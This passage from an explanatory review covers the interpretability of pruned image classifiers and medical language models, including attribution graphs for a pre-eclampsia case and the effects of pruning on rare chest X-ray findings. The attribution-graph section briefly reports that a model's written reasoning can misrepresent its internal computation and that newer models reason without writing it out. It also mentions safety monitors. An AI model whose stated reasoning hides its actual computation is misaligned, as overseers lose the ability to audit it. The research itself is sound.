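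For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ that any model's circuit had reached and compared the smallest circuits that reached it. The circuits of a distilled model with 90 per cent of its weights removed contained 15.9 per cent of the nodes when matched on κ, but 14.2 per cent when matched on simple agreement.

### More modular weights, slightly larger circuits

Pruning did make the weights more modular, meaning that they divided more cleanly into groups of nodes connected mainly to one another. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had found this in smaller networks, though it described them as still "rather monolithic", and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) developed the measure further. Zhang divided the neurons and connections of each layer's processing block into 12 groups and calculated

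normalised cut = sum over groups of (connection strength leaving the group / all connection strength attached to it)

A lower cut means better separated groups. Any network can be divided into groups, so the relevant result is how far the cut falls below that of the same weights in shuffled positions. This gap averaged 0.27 in the dense model, with or without extra training. It rose to 0.54 with 70 per cent of the weights removed and to 1.03 with 90 per cent removed.

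These numbers describe a modest separation. A gap of 0.54 across 12 groups means that the share of a group's connection strength leading outside the group was on average only 4.5 percentage points lower than in a shuffled network. The increase came mainly from which connections survived pruning. When Zhang shuffled weights only among the surviving positions, the gap was 0.33 at 70 per cent sparsity, the same as at 10 per cent.

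The circuits were slightly larger in the pruned models. In the dense model they contained about 15 per cent of the nodes on average, and in the pruned models they contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more, an increase of roughly 425 to 620 nodes on top of some 11,000. The extra training explained part of the increase, but at 70 per cent sparsity the circuits were still 0.58 percentage points larger than those of the retrained dense model.

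The evidence that pruning does not clearly shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. On 20 classes, removing the clamp turned the estimated growth into shrinkage of 0.18 points at 70 per cent sparsity and 2.32 points at 90 per cent, although both estimates were compatible with no change. The order of the training images had a larger effect. When the search processed all the images of a class before any others, the circuits of a 90 per cent sparse model were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's, compared with 1.46 points larger on the same classes when the order was shuffled. With resampling ablation, the growth persisted at 70 per cent sparsity but nearly disappeared at 90 per cent.

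The comparison can be misleading without these controls. An earlier version of the study, which lacked them, reported that circuits grew from 29.0 to 41.6 per cent of the nodes at 70 per cent sparsity, and Zhang concluded that pruning had spread each computation over more nodes. The revised version found growth of less than one percentage point. It also tested for spreading directly by measuring how many neurons one needs to read to identify a class, and found no increase up to 70 per cent sparsity.

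Removing 70 per cent of the weights at random would leave any set of nodes with about 3.3 times fewer connections, whether or not the set had anything to do with a decision. The earlier version also reported circuits with 2.5 times fewer connections, and a vendor could quote that figure as evidence of simplicity, but it does not show that the decisions are simpler. In DeiT-B, the pruned circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer connections than the dense ones, slightly less than the reduction that pruning alone would produce at 70 and 90 per cent.

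All of these circuits are imperfect copies. Zhang compared them at an average κ of 0.69, which corresponds to about 85 per cent agreement if the model accepts half the images. When Zhang required a κ of 0.8, only 24 of the 100 classes had circuits that reached it in every model, and the pruned models' circuits were still no smaller.

### Putting pruned weights back

If circuits depend so much on the search method, they might not correspond to anything the model uses. To test this, Zhang took the dense model's circuit for a class, pruned 70 per cent of all the model's weights without further training, and then restored some of the removed weights that lie inside the circuit. If the model relied on the circuit to recognise the class, restoring those weights should recover much of its lost ability to do so.

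Putting back weights anywhere might help, so the comparison restores equally many weights outside the circuit. Zhang drew them from the same layers and from weights with similar pruning scores. Without this precaution, the circuit might win only because it contained larger weights or sat in more important layers. The measure of success was

share of damage undone = (log-probability after repair − after pruning) / (before pruning − after pruning)

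where the log-probability is that of the correct class.

Restoring the circuit's weights undid 94 per cent of the damage from Wanda pruning, while restoring the same number of weights outside the circuit undid 8 per cent. For magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, the figures were 81 and 6 per cent. Restoring the circuit worked better for all 100 classes under both methods. In the main version of the test, Zhang restored only 3.6 per cent of the layers' weights after Wanda pruning, and average accuracy on the repaired class rose from 70 to 84 per cent.

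This is good evidence that the circuits are real because the search did not select for it. The search looked for nodes that could produce a decision while the others were fixed at their averages, which makes the lucky cancellations seen in language models more likely. There is no reason to expect such a cancellation to survive in a pruned network where all the other nodes are running. Choosing weights that suit the class does not fully explain the advantage. Recomputing the Wanda scores on images of the class, without any circuit, and restoring the highest-scoring weights undid 65 per cent of the damage, compared with 95 per cent for the circuit in the same experiment.

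A circuit can pass the test without being a readable explanation, or even a unique one. Two searches given the images in the same order produced circuits of similar size, but only about 65 per cent of the nodes that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. A circuit could also pass while relying on a bad reason for a diagnosis. If a chest X-ray model recognised pneumonia from text printed by a portable scanner, restoring the weights that detect the text would repair its pneumonia predictions very well. A clinical developer could use restoration to check that a circuit matters to a diagnosis, but would still need to find out what the circuit responds to.

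### Why deletion scores flatter pruned models

A deletion test removes pixels in the order a heatmap ranks them, starting with the highest. A low score is supposed to mean that the heatmap ranked the pixels the model relied on highest. Pruned models scored lower than unpruned ones, and the most heavily pruned models scored lowest.

Zhang then removed pixels in random order. The table gives the results for Wanda-pruned models that had extra training on the labels.

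| | Confidence before deletion | Deletion score, heatmap order | Deletion score, random order | Advantage of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.775 | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.178 |
| Dense, extra training | 0.889 | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.175 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.857 | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.137 |
| 90% of weights removed | 0.591 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.009 |

The model with 90 per cent of its weights removed loses confidence almost as fast when random pixels are deleted as when those its heatmap ranks as important are. Its excellent deletion score therefore reflects the model's fragility rather than the heatmap's quality. Dividing the score by the model's initial confidence does not solve the problem, because the score still falls (lower is better) from 0.265 in the dense model to 0.131 in the pruned one.

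The heatmaps of the 90 per cent sparse model are not necessarily worthless, because when random deletion already brings confidence close to zero, even a perfect heatmap has little room to do better. On the insertion test, the heatmap's advantage over random order grew slightly after pruning in distilled models, but insertion scores fell relative to confidence. Whether pruning appears to have helped or harmed the heatmaps therefore depends on the measure.

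Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, did report an improvement after pruning ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on ten ImageNet classes. As they removed the pixels ranked highest in the heatmaps, accuracy fell faster in moderately pruned models than in the dense one, which they took as a sign of more faithful heatmaps. They replaced the pixels with neighbouring colours, which disrupts the model less than black does. But they report neither a random-pixel baseline nor a dense model with the same extra training, so sensitivity to any pixel removal could explain some or all of the gain.

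Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, assessed heatmaps without deletion, by measuring how much of each one fell inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. Two convolutional networks improved in both accuracy and heatmap quality when lightly pruned, with 15 and about 26 per cent of their weights removed. The vision transformer ViT-B/32 showed no such improvement at any pruning level. However, this measure rewards plausibility. If a model relies on the background, its heatmap should fall outside the outline, so a medical version of the test would penalise a heatmap that exposed a shortcut.

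### Sparsity during training and after it

Zhang's result seems to conflict with that of Gao and colleagues, whose sparse language models had circuits 16 times smaller than those of dense models. Part of the difference arises because Gao and colleagues counted connections, while Zhang counted nodes in the main comparison. But one of Gao and colleagues' circuits had only 12 nodes, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the whole difference.

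The most likely explanation is that the weights were removed after training. By then, the dense model had learned to spread its computation over thousands of nodes, and Wanda removed the connections that mattered least to that computation. Two more passes of gentle training then repaired the computation without replacing it. Gao and colleagues limited the connections during training, so their models had to learn a computation that fitted the limit. Their models were also far sparser, had limits on activations as well as weights, and performed much simpler tasks. Nobody has yet separated these factors by training a vision transformer under the same limits and running Zhang's tests on it.

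A result from language models suggests that starting from a dense model is not the obstacle. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took finished models and trained them further to

minimise the number of attention connections, while keeping prediction loss at or below a target

Whenever the loss is below the target, the method increases the pressure to remove connections, so the model keeps reorganising as long as the loss allows. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 per cent of its attention connections and OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent, with almost no increase in loss. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. Unlike Wanda, this training rewards the model for finding a sparser way to do the task. However, Draye and colleagues compared these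 circuits with those in the original models, and for each model reported whichever kind of ablation gave the smallest circuits, so the reduction might be smaller under Zhang's controls.

Researchers can also find compact circuits without making the model sparse. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) used a new search method on unpruned vision transformers and found circuits that kept nearly all the models' accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the connections. The strongest existing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Circuit size can evidently depend far more on the search method than it did on pruning in Zhang's experiments, so a vendor's figure for circuit size means little unless the reader knows which search method produced it.

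### What a hospital can infer from a sparsity figure

If a vendor tells a hospital that it has removed 90 per cent of the weights from a diagnostic model, the hospital can infer that the model has fewer numbers to store, but not that its decisions involve fewer nodes, its neurons have clearer meanings or its heatmaps are more faithful. Zhang found no consistent improvement in any of these.

The figure also does not show that the pruned model behaves like the original. At 90 per cent sparsity, DeiT-III's top prediction matched the dense model's on only about two-thirds of images. At 70 per cent sparsity, it matched on 88 to 91 per cent, depending on the pruning method and how Zhang retrained the model. After extra training, the dense model matched its own original predictions on 90 per cent of images, so even a routine update can change one prediction in ten. A hospital that had validated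 the original would have to validate the new version separately.

Average accuracy would not be enough for that validation, because pruning harms some classes much more than others. At 90 per cent sparsity, Wanda and magnitude pruning damaged largely the same classes, and those with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy (correlations of 0.40 to 0.54). If medical models behave similarly, diagnoses that use more of the network would tend to lose more accuracy. The hospital should ask for accuracy on each diagnosis before and after pruning, with enough patients per diagnosis to distinguish a real loss from noise. Zhang had 50 test images per class, and at 70 per cent sparsity the differences between classes were about as large as those caused by the extra training alone.

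## Tracing a diagnosis inside a large language model

Pruning changes a model to make it easier to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic instead left the model unchanged and built a second, sparser network to interpret it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of the paper's examples is a medical case.

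The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly high. The model had to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely completions were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, which the prompt did not mention. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure.

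After answering, the model wrote a rationale that named pre-eclampsia. This rationale cannot have produced the answer, because it came afterward, though a doctor might still find it reassuring. Lindsey and colleagues also note that a model's written reasoning often misrepresents its internal computation. The model might have used a diagnosis to choose the question, or it might have learned only that passages listing these symptoms tend to mention eyesight next.

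### How to make an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the steps behind one answer to one prompt. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, on the model's processing blocks, which are the layers of neurons that work on one token at a time. The transcoder predicts each block's output from a few active features. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

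Putting the transcoder in place of the blocks gives a "replacement model", which is easier to read but is only an approximation. Haiku's transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, where zero would be a perfect copy. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.)

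For a single prompt, the team closed this gap by adding error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine where each token takes information from, and the numbers that normalisation divides by, at their values from the original run. The patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features follow the original model's steps, because the error nodes would make up the difference however poor the features were.

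With those parts frozen, the effects of features on one another simply add up. Each link in the graph has the value

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming links. Suppose a pre-eclampsia feature receives 2.0 from features for pregnancy, 1.2 from blood pressure, 0.3 from liver enzymes and 0.5 from an error node. The total is 4.0. Half of it comes from pregnancy, and an eighth comes from something that nobody can interpret.

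The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. A pruning step scores each node by its influence on the answer along all routes and removes the weakest from the graph, without changing the model. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and lowers the share of behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and pruning at the default settings left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

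### From symptoms to a question

In the pregnant patient's graph, Lindsey and colleagues grouped together features for the word "pre-eclampsia", for symptoms of the condition, and for any discussion of it. Features for the patient's pregnancy, pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results fed into this group, which fed into features for further signs of pre-eclampsia, including the two that the model was most likely to name. Features for a rival explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were active at the same time.

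*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that if the model had only been matching text, the links should have run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances". The route through a diagnosis suggests that the model did more than match text, but it does not rule out a direct route as well. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of route when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one through Texas and one that bypassed it.

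Transcoders can also get the number of steps wrong by rewriting a chain of steps as a sum of single steps, as the toy logic model in the first section showed. This error would tend to hide a middle step such as pre-eclampsia, not invent one. It therefore does not explain this finding, though it could have hidden other steps.

Pregnancy had by far the strongest link to the diagnosis of pre-eclampsia, blood pressure had the second strongest, and the rest contributed weakly. Pre-eclampsia can begin after delivery, when a note may no longer describe the patient as pregnant. If the model depends as heavily on pregnancy as the graph suggests, it may miss the diagnosis in a woman who gave birth three days ago, even if her blood pressure is the same. It may also suggest pre-eclampsia too readily in a pregnant woman with gallstones. A clinician could test both cases with a few new prompts, but Lindsey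 and colleagues do not report trying such variations.

### Suppressing the diagnosis

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, a stronger change than switching them off. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

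This shows that the suppressed features matter for this answer in the model itself, which is evidence of necessity, in the first section's sense, for one patient. It is better evidence than the written rationale, which would have looked the same if the diagnosis had played no part in choosing the question. The team also fixed its labels and groups before measuring the effects, so it could not adjust them to fit the results.

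The change in the answer is the most informative part of the result, because the technique guarantees that features before a chosen layer respond as the graph predicts. It does this by holding the model's activations fixed up to that layer. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. They keep attention frozen during the intervention, although in normal use a change in the diagnosis might shift the model's attention.

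The cause of the new answer is less certain. "Decreased appetite" fits the rival diagnosis but also many other illnesses, and the experiment did not show that the gallbladder features produced it. Suppressing both groups of features together would help settle this. Suppressing an unrelated but equally active group would also help, by testing whether any disturbance of this size changes the answer.

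The researchers ran a more demanding test on the Dallas example. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Many kinds of damage could make a model stop giving an answer, but few would make it name the capital of the substituted state. A medical version could replace the pre-eclampsia features with those for meningitis and check whether the model asks about a stiff neck.

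Nobody showed that the pathway could produce the answer on its own. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure this for their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that mark a prompt as a math problem.

### Three more patients

Lindsey and colleagues drew graphs for three other patients but reported no suppression experiments on them. For a woman with a sudden, severe headache at the gym, the model suggested asking about neck stiffness, and the graph showed features for bleeding around the brain leading to that suggestion. Features for symptoms of meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not especially likely. For a student with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, the model suggested asking about a rash, and the graph showed meningitis features leading to that suggestion.

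The third patient was a 45-year-old man with a month of worsening fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure promoted this suggestion and received input from the swelling and breathlessness, as a doctor would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also promoted it, but they received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or responding to the danger of one of them.

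An auditor would want to investigate this kind of gap, because the model may have raised acute coronary syndrome for a poor reason or for a good one that the graph failed to capture. A cardiologist could not tell which from the graph alone, and so would not know whether to distrust the model or the graph.

### What a graph can miss

The four patients have textbook symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the pre-eclampsia case as a proof of concept. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all subjects, and the published examples come from that quarter. Nobody has reported the rate for medical prompts. Clinicians most need an explanation when a case is unusual, and the selected examples give little idea of how often they would get one.

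When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software written in garbled capitals and misspellings, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. Hospital notes full of abbreviations and typing errors might cause a milder version of this problem.

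The method also does not explain how attention patterns form, because it holds them fixed. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features marking B as the right option. It did not show how the model had matched the question to 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns. The method may therefore reveal little about how medical models answer multiple-choice examination questions, which developers often use to test them.

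The graphs also show only active features, so like the contribution scores for image classifiers, they can omit the effect of an absent finding. If a normal blood test suppressed a feature for liver disease, that feature would not appear unless a researcher already suspected its role and added it.

Researchers use their own judgement to label and group the features. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered all their needs. They also mislabelled features in simple addition, where they could check every case. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels such as "pre-eclampsia" are harder to check, and other researchers have since asked medical experts to predict what such features respond to.

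The model may also represent one concept with many features. The team wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Descriptions of two patients with pre-eclampsia might therefore activate different sets of features, which would make it hard to tell whether the model had reasoned about both patients in the same way.

Pruning removes part of what an auditor might look for. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less clinically sound than others. They also report that many medical features outside the diagram were active in the pregnant patient's case. An unsound influence that had little effect on this answer is easy to prune away, but it could decide the outcome in a borderline case.

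Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more broadly. Across pairs of features, the influence a graph assigned to one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments, but a doctor should not treat every link as a fact about the model. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the important computation in a safety audit.

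### Faster graphs for single prompts

A trained researcher can often identify the main steps in a graph in ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. That might be acceptable when a hospital investigates a serious error, but not during a consultation. Several laboratories have since reproduced and extended the method, and Neuronpedia hosts their results and graphs for other models. Much of the later work has tried to reduce the manual work involved.

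Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, it found a group for the middle step. Its groups scored as well on automated measures of interpretability as groups made by people. The researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had another language model flag the interesting ones for human review. They present this as a proof of concept. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also proposes a way to group features automatically.

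The capital-city questions have one known middle step, whereas a differential diagnosis has several candidates of uncertain weight. *ADAG* (2026) comes closer to medicine, with experiments on harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. *ADAG* also uses a language model to summarise the groups. This saves time but adds another possible source of error, because a fluent label can be wrong and a busy clinician is unlikely to check it against the underlying features.

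Computing a graph can also take time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3, which handles images as well as text. A graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on one high-end processor. The experiments were not medical, but tracing one answer about a chest X-ray would presumably take at least as long.

### Sparse autoencoders in medical language models

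Other researchers have looked for medical features without tracing how they connect. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports that clinical concepts form identifiable centres inside the general-purpose Qwen and Gemma models. The work so far covers broad chapters of medicine, and the paper proposes tracing circuits between finer concepts later.

The same paper lists known faults of sparse autoencoders. They absorb narrow concepts into broader ones, leave part of the signal unexplained and learn different features when researchers retrain them on the same data. The last fault resembles the instability of P-NET's rankings, but here the features used to explain the medical model can change while the model itself stays the same.

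*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) edits features in models that write radiology reports. It selects features by how changing them affects particular types of error in the reports. The method also worked on CheXOne, a chest X-ray model trained differently. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) raises the possibility of using such edits to suppress unsafe behaviour.

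Correcting a model by editing it is different from auditing it. If suppressing a feature makes a model report fewer nonexistent fractures, the feature affects how often the model reports fractures, but it may not have caused any particular mistake. Suppressing it might only make the model more cautious about every finding.

A plausible set of medical features also needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan statistics found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Developers of a radiology model could run the same autoencoder on an untrained copy and count how many of the resulting features a radiologist would accept as meaningful. The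 untrained copy would serve the same purpose as the shuffled labels in the tests of P-NET.

### Whether a complete account is feasible

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to explain whole models by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

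Part of Anthropic's new work translates a model's activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are still too complex to understand without expert interpretation. Lindsey reports more success with translation and says that such tools underlie monitors the company already runs, although they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. A doctor could read a sentence much faster than a graph, but the sentence would still need testing, for example by suppressing the diagnosis it names and checking whether the model's answer changes.

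Explanations that do not rely on a model's own account are becoming more important. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2, a far more capable model than the one in the pre-eclampsia study, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A clinician who reads only such a model's written reasoning may see less of how it reached a diagnosis.

Some researchers are more optimistic about the mechanisms themselves. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers can understand most neurons in large models directly, without a second network to untangle them. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses in one Qwen model have one main job. Others doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center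 wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could build the pre-eclampsia graph from the model's own neurons, without a transcoder or error nodes to account for what it misses. They would still have to explain the attention patterns and show that a graph helps doctors recognise wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

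## Pruned chest X-ray and skin-lesion classifiers

Zhang found that pruning harms some kinds of photograph much more than others. In medical classifiers, it tends to harm the rare disease classes most. The experiments in this section used real chest X-rays and skin-lesion images unless stated otherwise. They tested the models' predictions and heatmaps, but nobody searched these models for circuits.

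### Which diseases a pruned model loses first

In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023), Holste, Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise about 20 findings on chest X-rays. They trained 30 networks with different random seeds on each of two collections, NIH-CXR-LT (112,120 images) and MIMIC-CXR-LT (257,018 images). They then zeroed up to 95 per cent of each network's weights, starting with the smallest, without retraining.

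The researchers scored the networks by average precision. For one disease, this is calculated by ranking the X-rays by the model's score for that disease and finding, at each true case, the share of images up to and including that one that are true cases. Average precision is the mean of those shares. If the only two true cases rank first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

Average precision across all findings first fell significantly at 65 per cent sparsity on NIH-CXR-LT and 60 per cent on MIMIC-CXR-LT. For diseases that appeared more often in training, the team could generally remove more weights before average precision fell by a fifth (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.93). At 95 per cent sparsity, rare diseases had also lost more average precision, with a correlation of 0.75 on both datasets.

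Part of this pattern may come from the arithmetic of average precision. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the finding. In the NIH test set, that share is 38 per cent for "no finding", which counts as a class, and 0.26 per cent for a calcified aorta. Suppose the intact model scores 0.60 on the first and 0.10 on the second. If pruning reduces both to random guessing, the first score falls by 37 per cent and the second by 97 per cent, although the model has lost all ability to identify either class. The distortion is greatest for the most common classes. Subtracting the random-guessing score before comparing diseases would remove it.

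Holste and colleagues also reported evidence in the same study that does not depend on average precision. They examined the 5 per cent of NIH test images for which the ranking of possible findings differed most between the intact networks and those with 90 per cent of their weights removed. The five rarest classes appeared 3 to 15 times as often in these images as in the rest, and images with four or more diseases appeared 3.2 times as often. Pruning therefore seems to change the model's output more for rare diseases than for common ones. However, at 90 per cent sparsity these networks were far past the point where overall performance falls steeply, so hospitals would be unlikely to install them.

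Performance also declined in similar ways for diseases that often occur together. Emphysema and pneumomediastinum (air in the central part of the chest) differ greatly in frequency, but their curves were much closer than that difference predicted. The network may use some of the same nodes for both, or the curves may be similar because the two diseases share many test images. Ablating the circuit for one disease and measuring how much performance drops on the other would help distinguish these explanations.

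Developers may be able to reduce the harm. *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) notes that general pruning methods often perform worse on underrepresented groups of patients, and describes alternatives that account for these groups. One of them, FairGrape, calculates how much each weight matters to each group and prunes to preserve the balance between them. It requires each patient's group, which hospitals may not record. A version that protected rare diseases would need only the diagnoses, which a classifier's training data already contain.

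### Six radiologists and 240 X-rays

Holste and colleagues also asked whether a radiologist would notice anything in common among the images on which the intact and pruned networks disagreed. Six radiologists each judged a different set of 40 X-rays, half of them images of this kind, and saw the labels that came with each image.

| | Networks disagreed | Other images | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
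| Radiologist fully agreed with the labels | 55% | 57.5% | 0.35 |
| Image quality (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty of diagnosis (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

The paper's abstract presents all three differences as findings, but none was statistically significant. The difference in agreement was 66 images against 69. With only 120 images in each group, the study could have missed real differences, so it doesn't settle whether the disputed images are harder or worse labelled.

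More troublingly, the radiologists did not fully agree with the labels on more than 40 per cent of the ordinary images. Full agreement is a strict standard when an image can have several labels. Even so, some of the labels are probably wrong, so a fall in average precision on these data means that a model agrees less with labels that may be wrong.

The study did not test whether radiologists can audit a pruned model, because it showed them neither the model's predictions nor an explanation of those predictions. Showing them both models' answers and asking which was right would have been a closer test.

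### Measuring heatmaps before and after pruning

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning*, repeated the work with more pruning methods and added heatmaps. They trained ResNet-50 and the smaller DenseNet-121 on both the NIH X-rays and ISIC-2019, a collection of skin-lesion images in eight categories. They tested four pruning methods at 20 levels of sparsity from 0 to 95 per cent, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 960 configurations.

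The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Each channel k in that layer has an activation Fₖ at every position in a coarse grid over the image. Grad-CAM computes

heat at a position = max(0, α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + … + αₙFₙ)

where αₖ is the slope of the disease score with respect to channel k, averaged over all positions. A channel therefore adds heat where it is active if raising it would raise the score.

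To measure stability, Khalid and colleagues took the hottest 20 per cent of pixels in the dense model's map and in the pruned model's map, and calculated

overlap = pixels in both sets / pixels in either set

In a 100-pixel image, each map marks 20 pixels. If the two maps share 10 marked pixels, their overlap is 10/30 = 0.33, even though half the pixels marked in each map are also marked in the other. Two random maps would share about 4 marked pixels, for an overlap of 4/36 = 0.11.

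To measure faithfulness, they masked the image in 20 steps, starting with the hottest regions, and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average fall as a share of the starting probability:

AOPC = average over the steps of (p₀ − pₜ) / p₀

Suppose a model gives a patient with pneumonia a probability of 0.80, and four steps of masking lower it to 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. These are falls of 25, 50, 75 and 75 per cent from the starting probability, so the AOPC, which is their average, is 0.56. If a pruned model starts at 0.04 and falls to 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, its AOPC is also 0.56. A pruned model can therefore have a high AOPC even if it no longer recognises the disease. Khalid and colleagues also left out cases with a starting probability below 0.01, which excludes some of the patients whose disease the pruned model missed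 most completely.

AOPC can also mislead when researchers compare different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When every input is 1, both models output 1, and multiplying each input by its weight explains either output perfectly. Yet removing the inputs from largest contribution to smallest gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one input. In tests on language models, the highest AOPC that any ordering could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Pruning could also change this maximum, so a change in AOPC may reflect how many regions the model uses rather than how well the heatmap ranks them.

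### Four pruning methods

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, and random pruning, the baseline, removes any. The other two methods use slopes. SNIP gives each weight the score

|weight × slope of the training loss with respect to that weight|

and removes the weights with the lowest scores, which should affect the loss least. GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the flow of the training signal. The last column of the table gives the share of slopes that were close to zero in Grad-CAM's layer for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, with 95 per cent of the weights removed. In the dense model the share was 29.2 per cent.

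| Method | Retrained after pruning? | Average precision | Overlap with dense heatmap | AOPC | Slopes near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | yes | declines gradually | declines gradually | fairly steady | 30.0% |
| GraSP | yes | drops at once, then declines slowly | drops at once, then levels off | fairly steady | 76.3% |
| Magnitude | no | holds up, then collapses | nearly perfect, then collapses | holds up, then collapses | 100.0% |
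| Random | no | collapses early | collapses early | near zero early | 96.5% |

Rare diseases generally lost average precision earlier and more severely under all four methods. This extends the 2023 result to networks trained on the medical images after pruning (SNIP and GraSP), so retraining evidently does not remove the pattern. The arithmetic problem with relative falls also applies here, and with three seeds instead of 30, chance is more likely to push a rare disease past the 20 per cent mark early.

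Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns many redundant features for a common disease and relies on fewer pathways for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove a pathway used to detect the rare disease. They did not test this. In Zhang's photographs, the classes with *larger* circuits tended to lose more, which is a reason to doubt the suggestion. But those classes had similar numbers of training images, so frequency could not have had much effect. Searching a dense X-ray model for the circuit it uses to detect each disease, before pruning the model, would test the suggestion directly.

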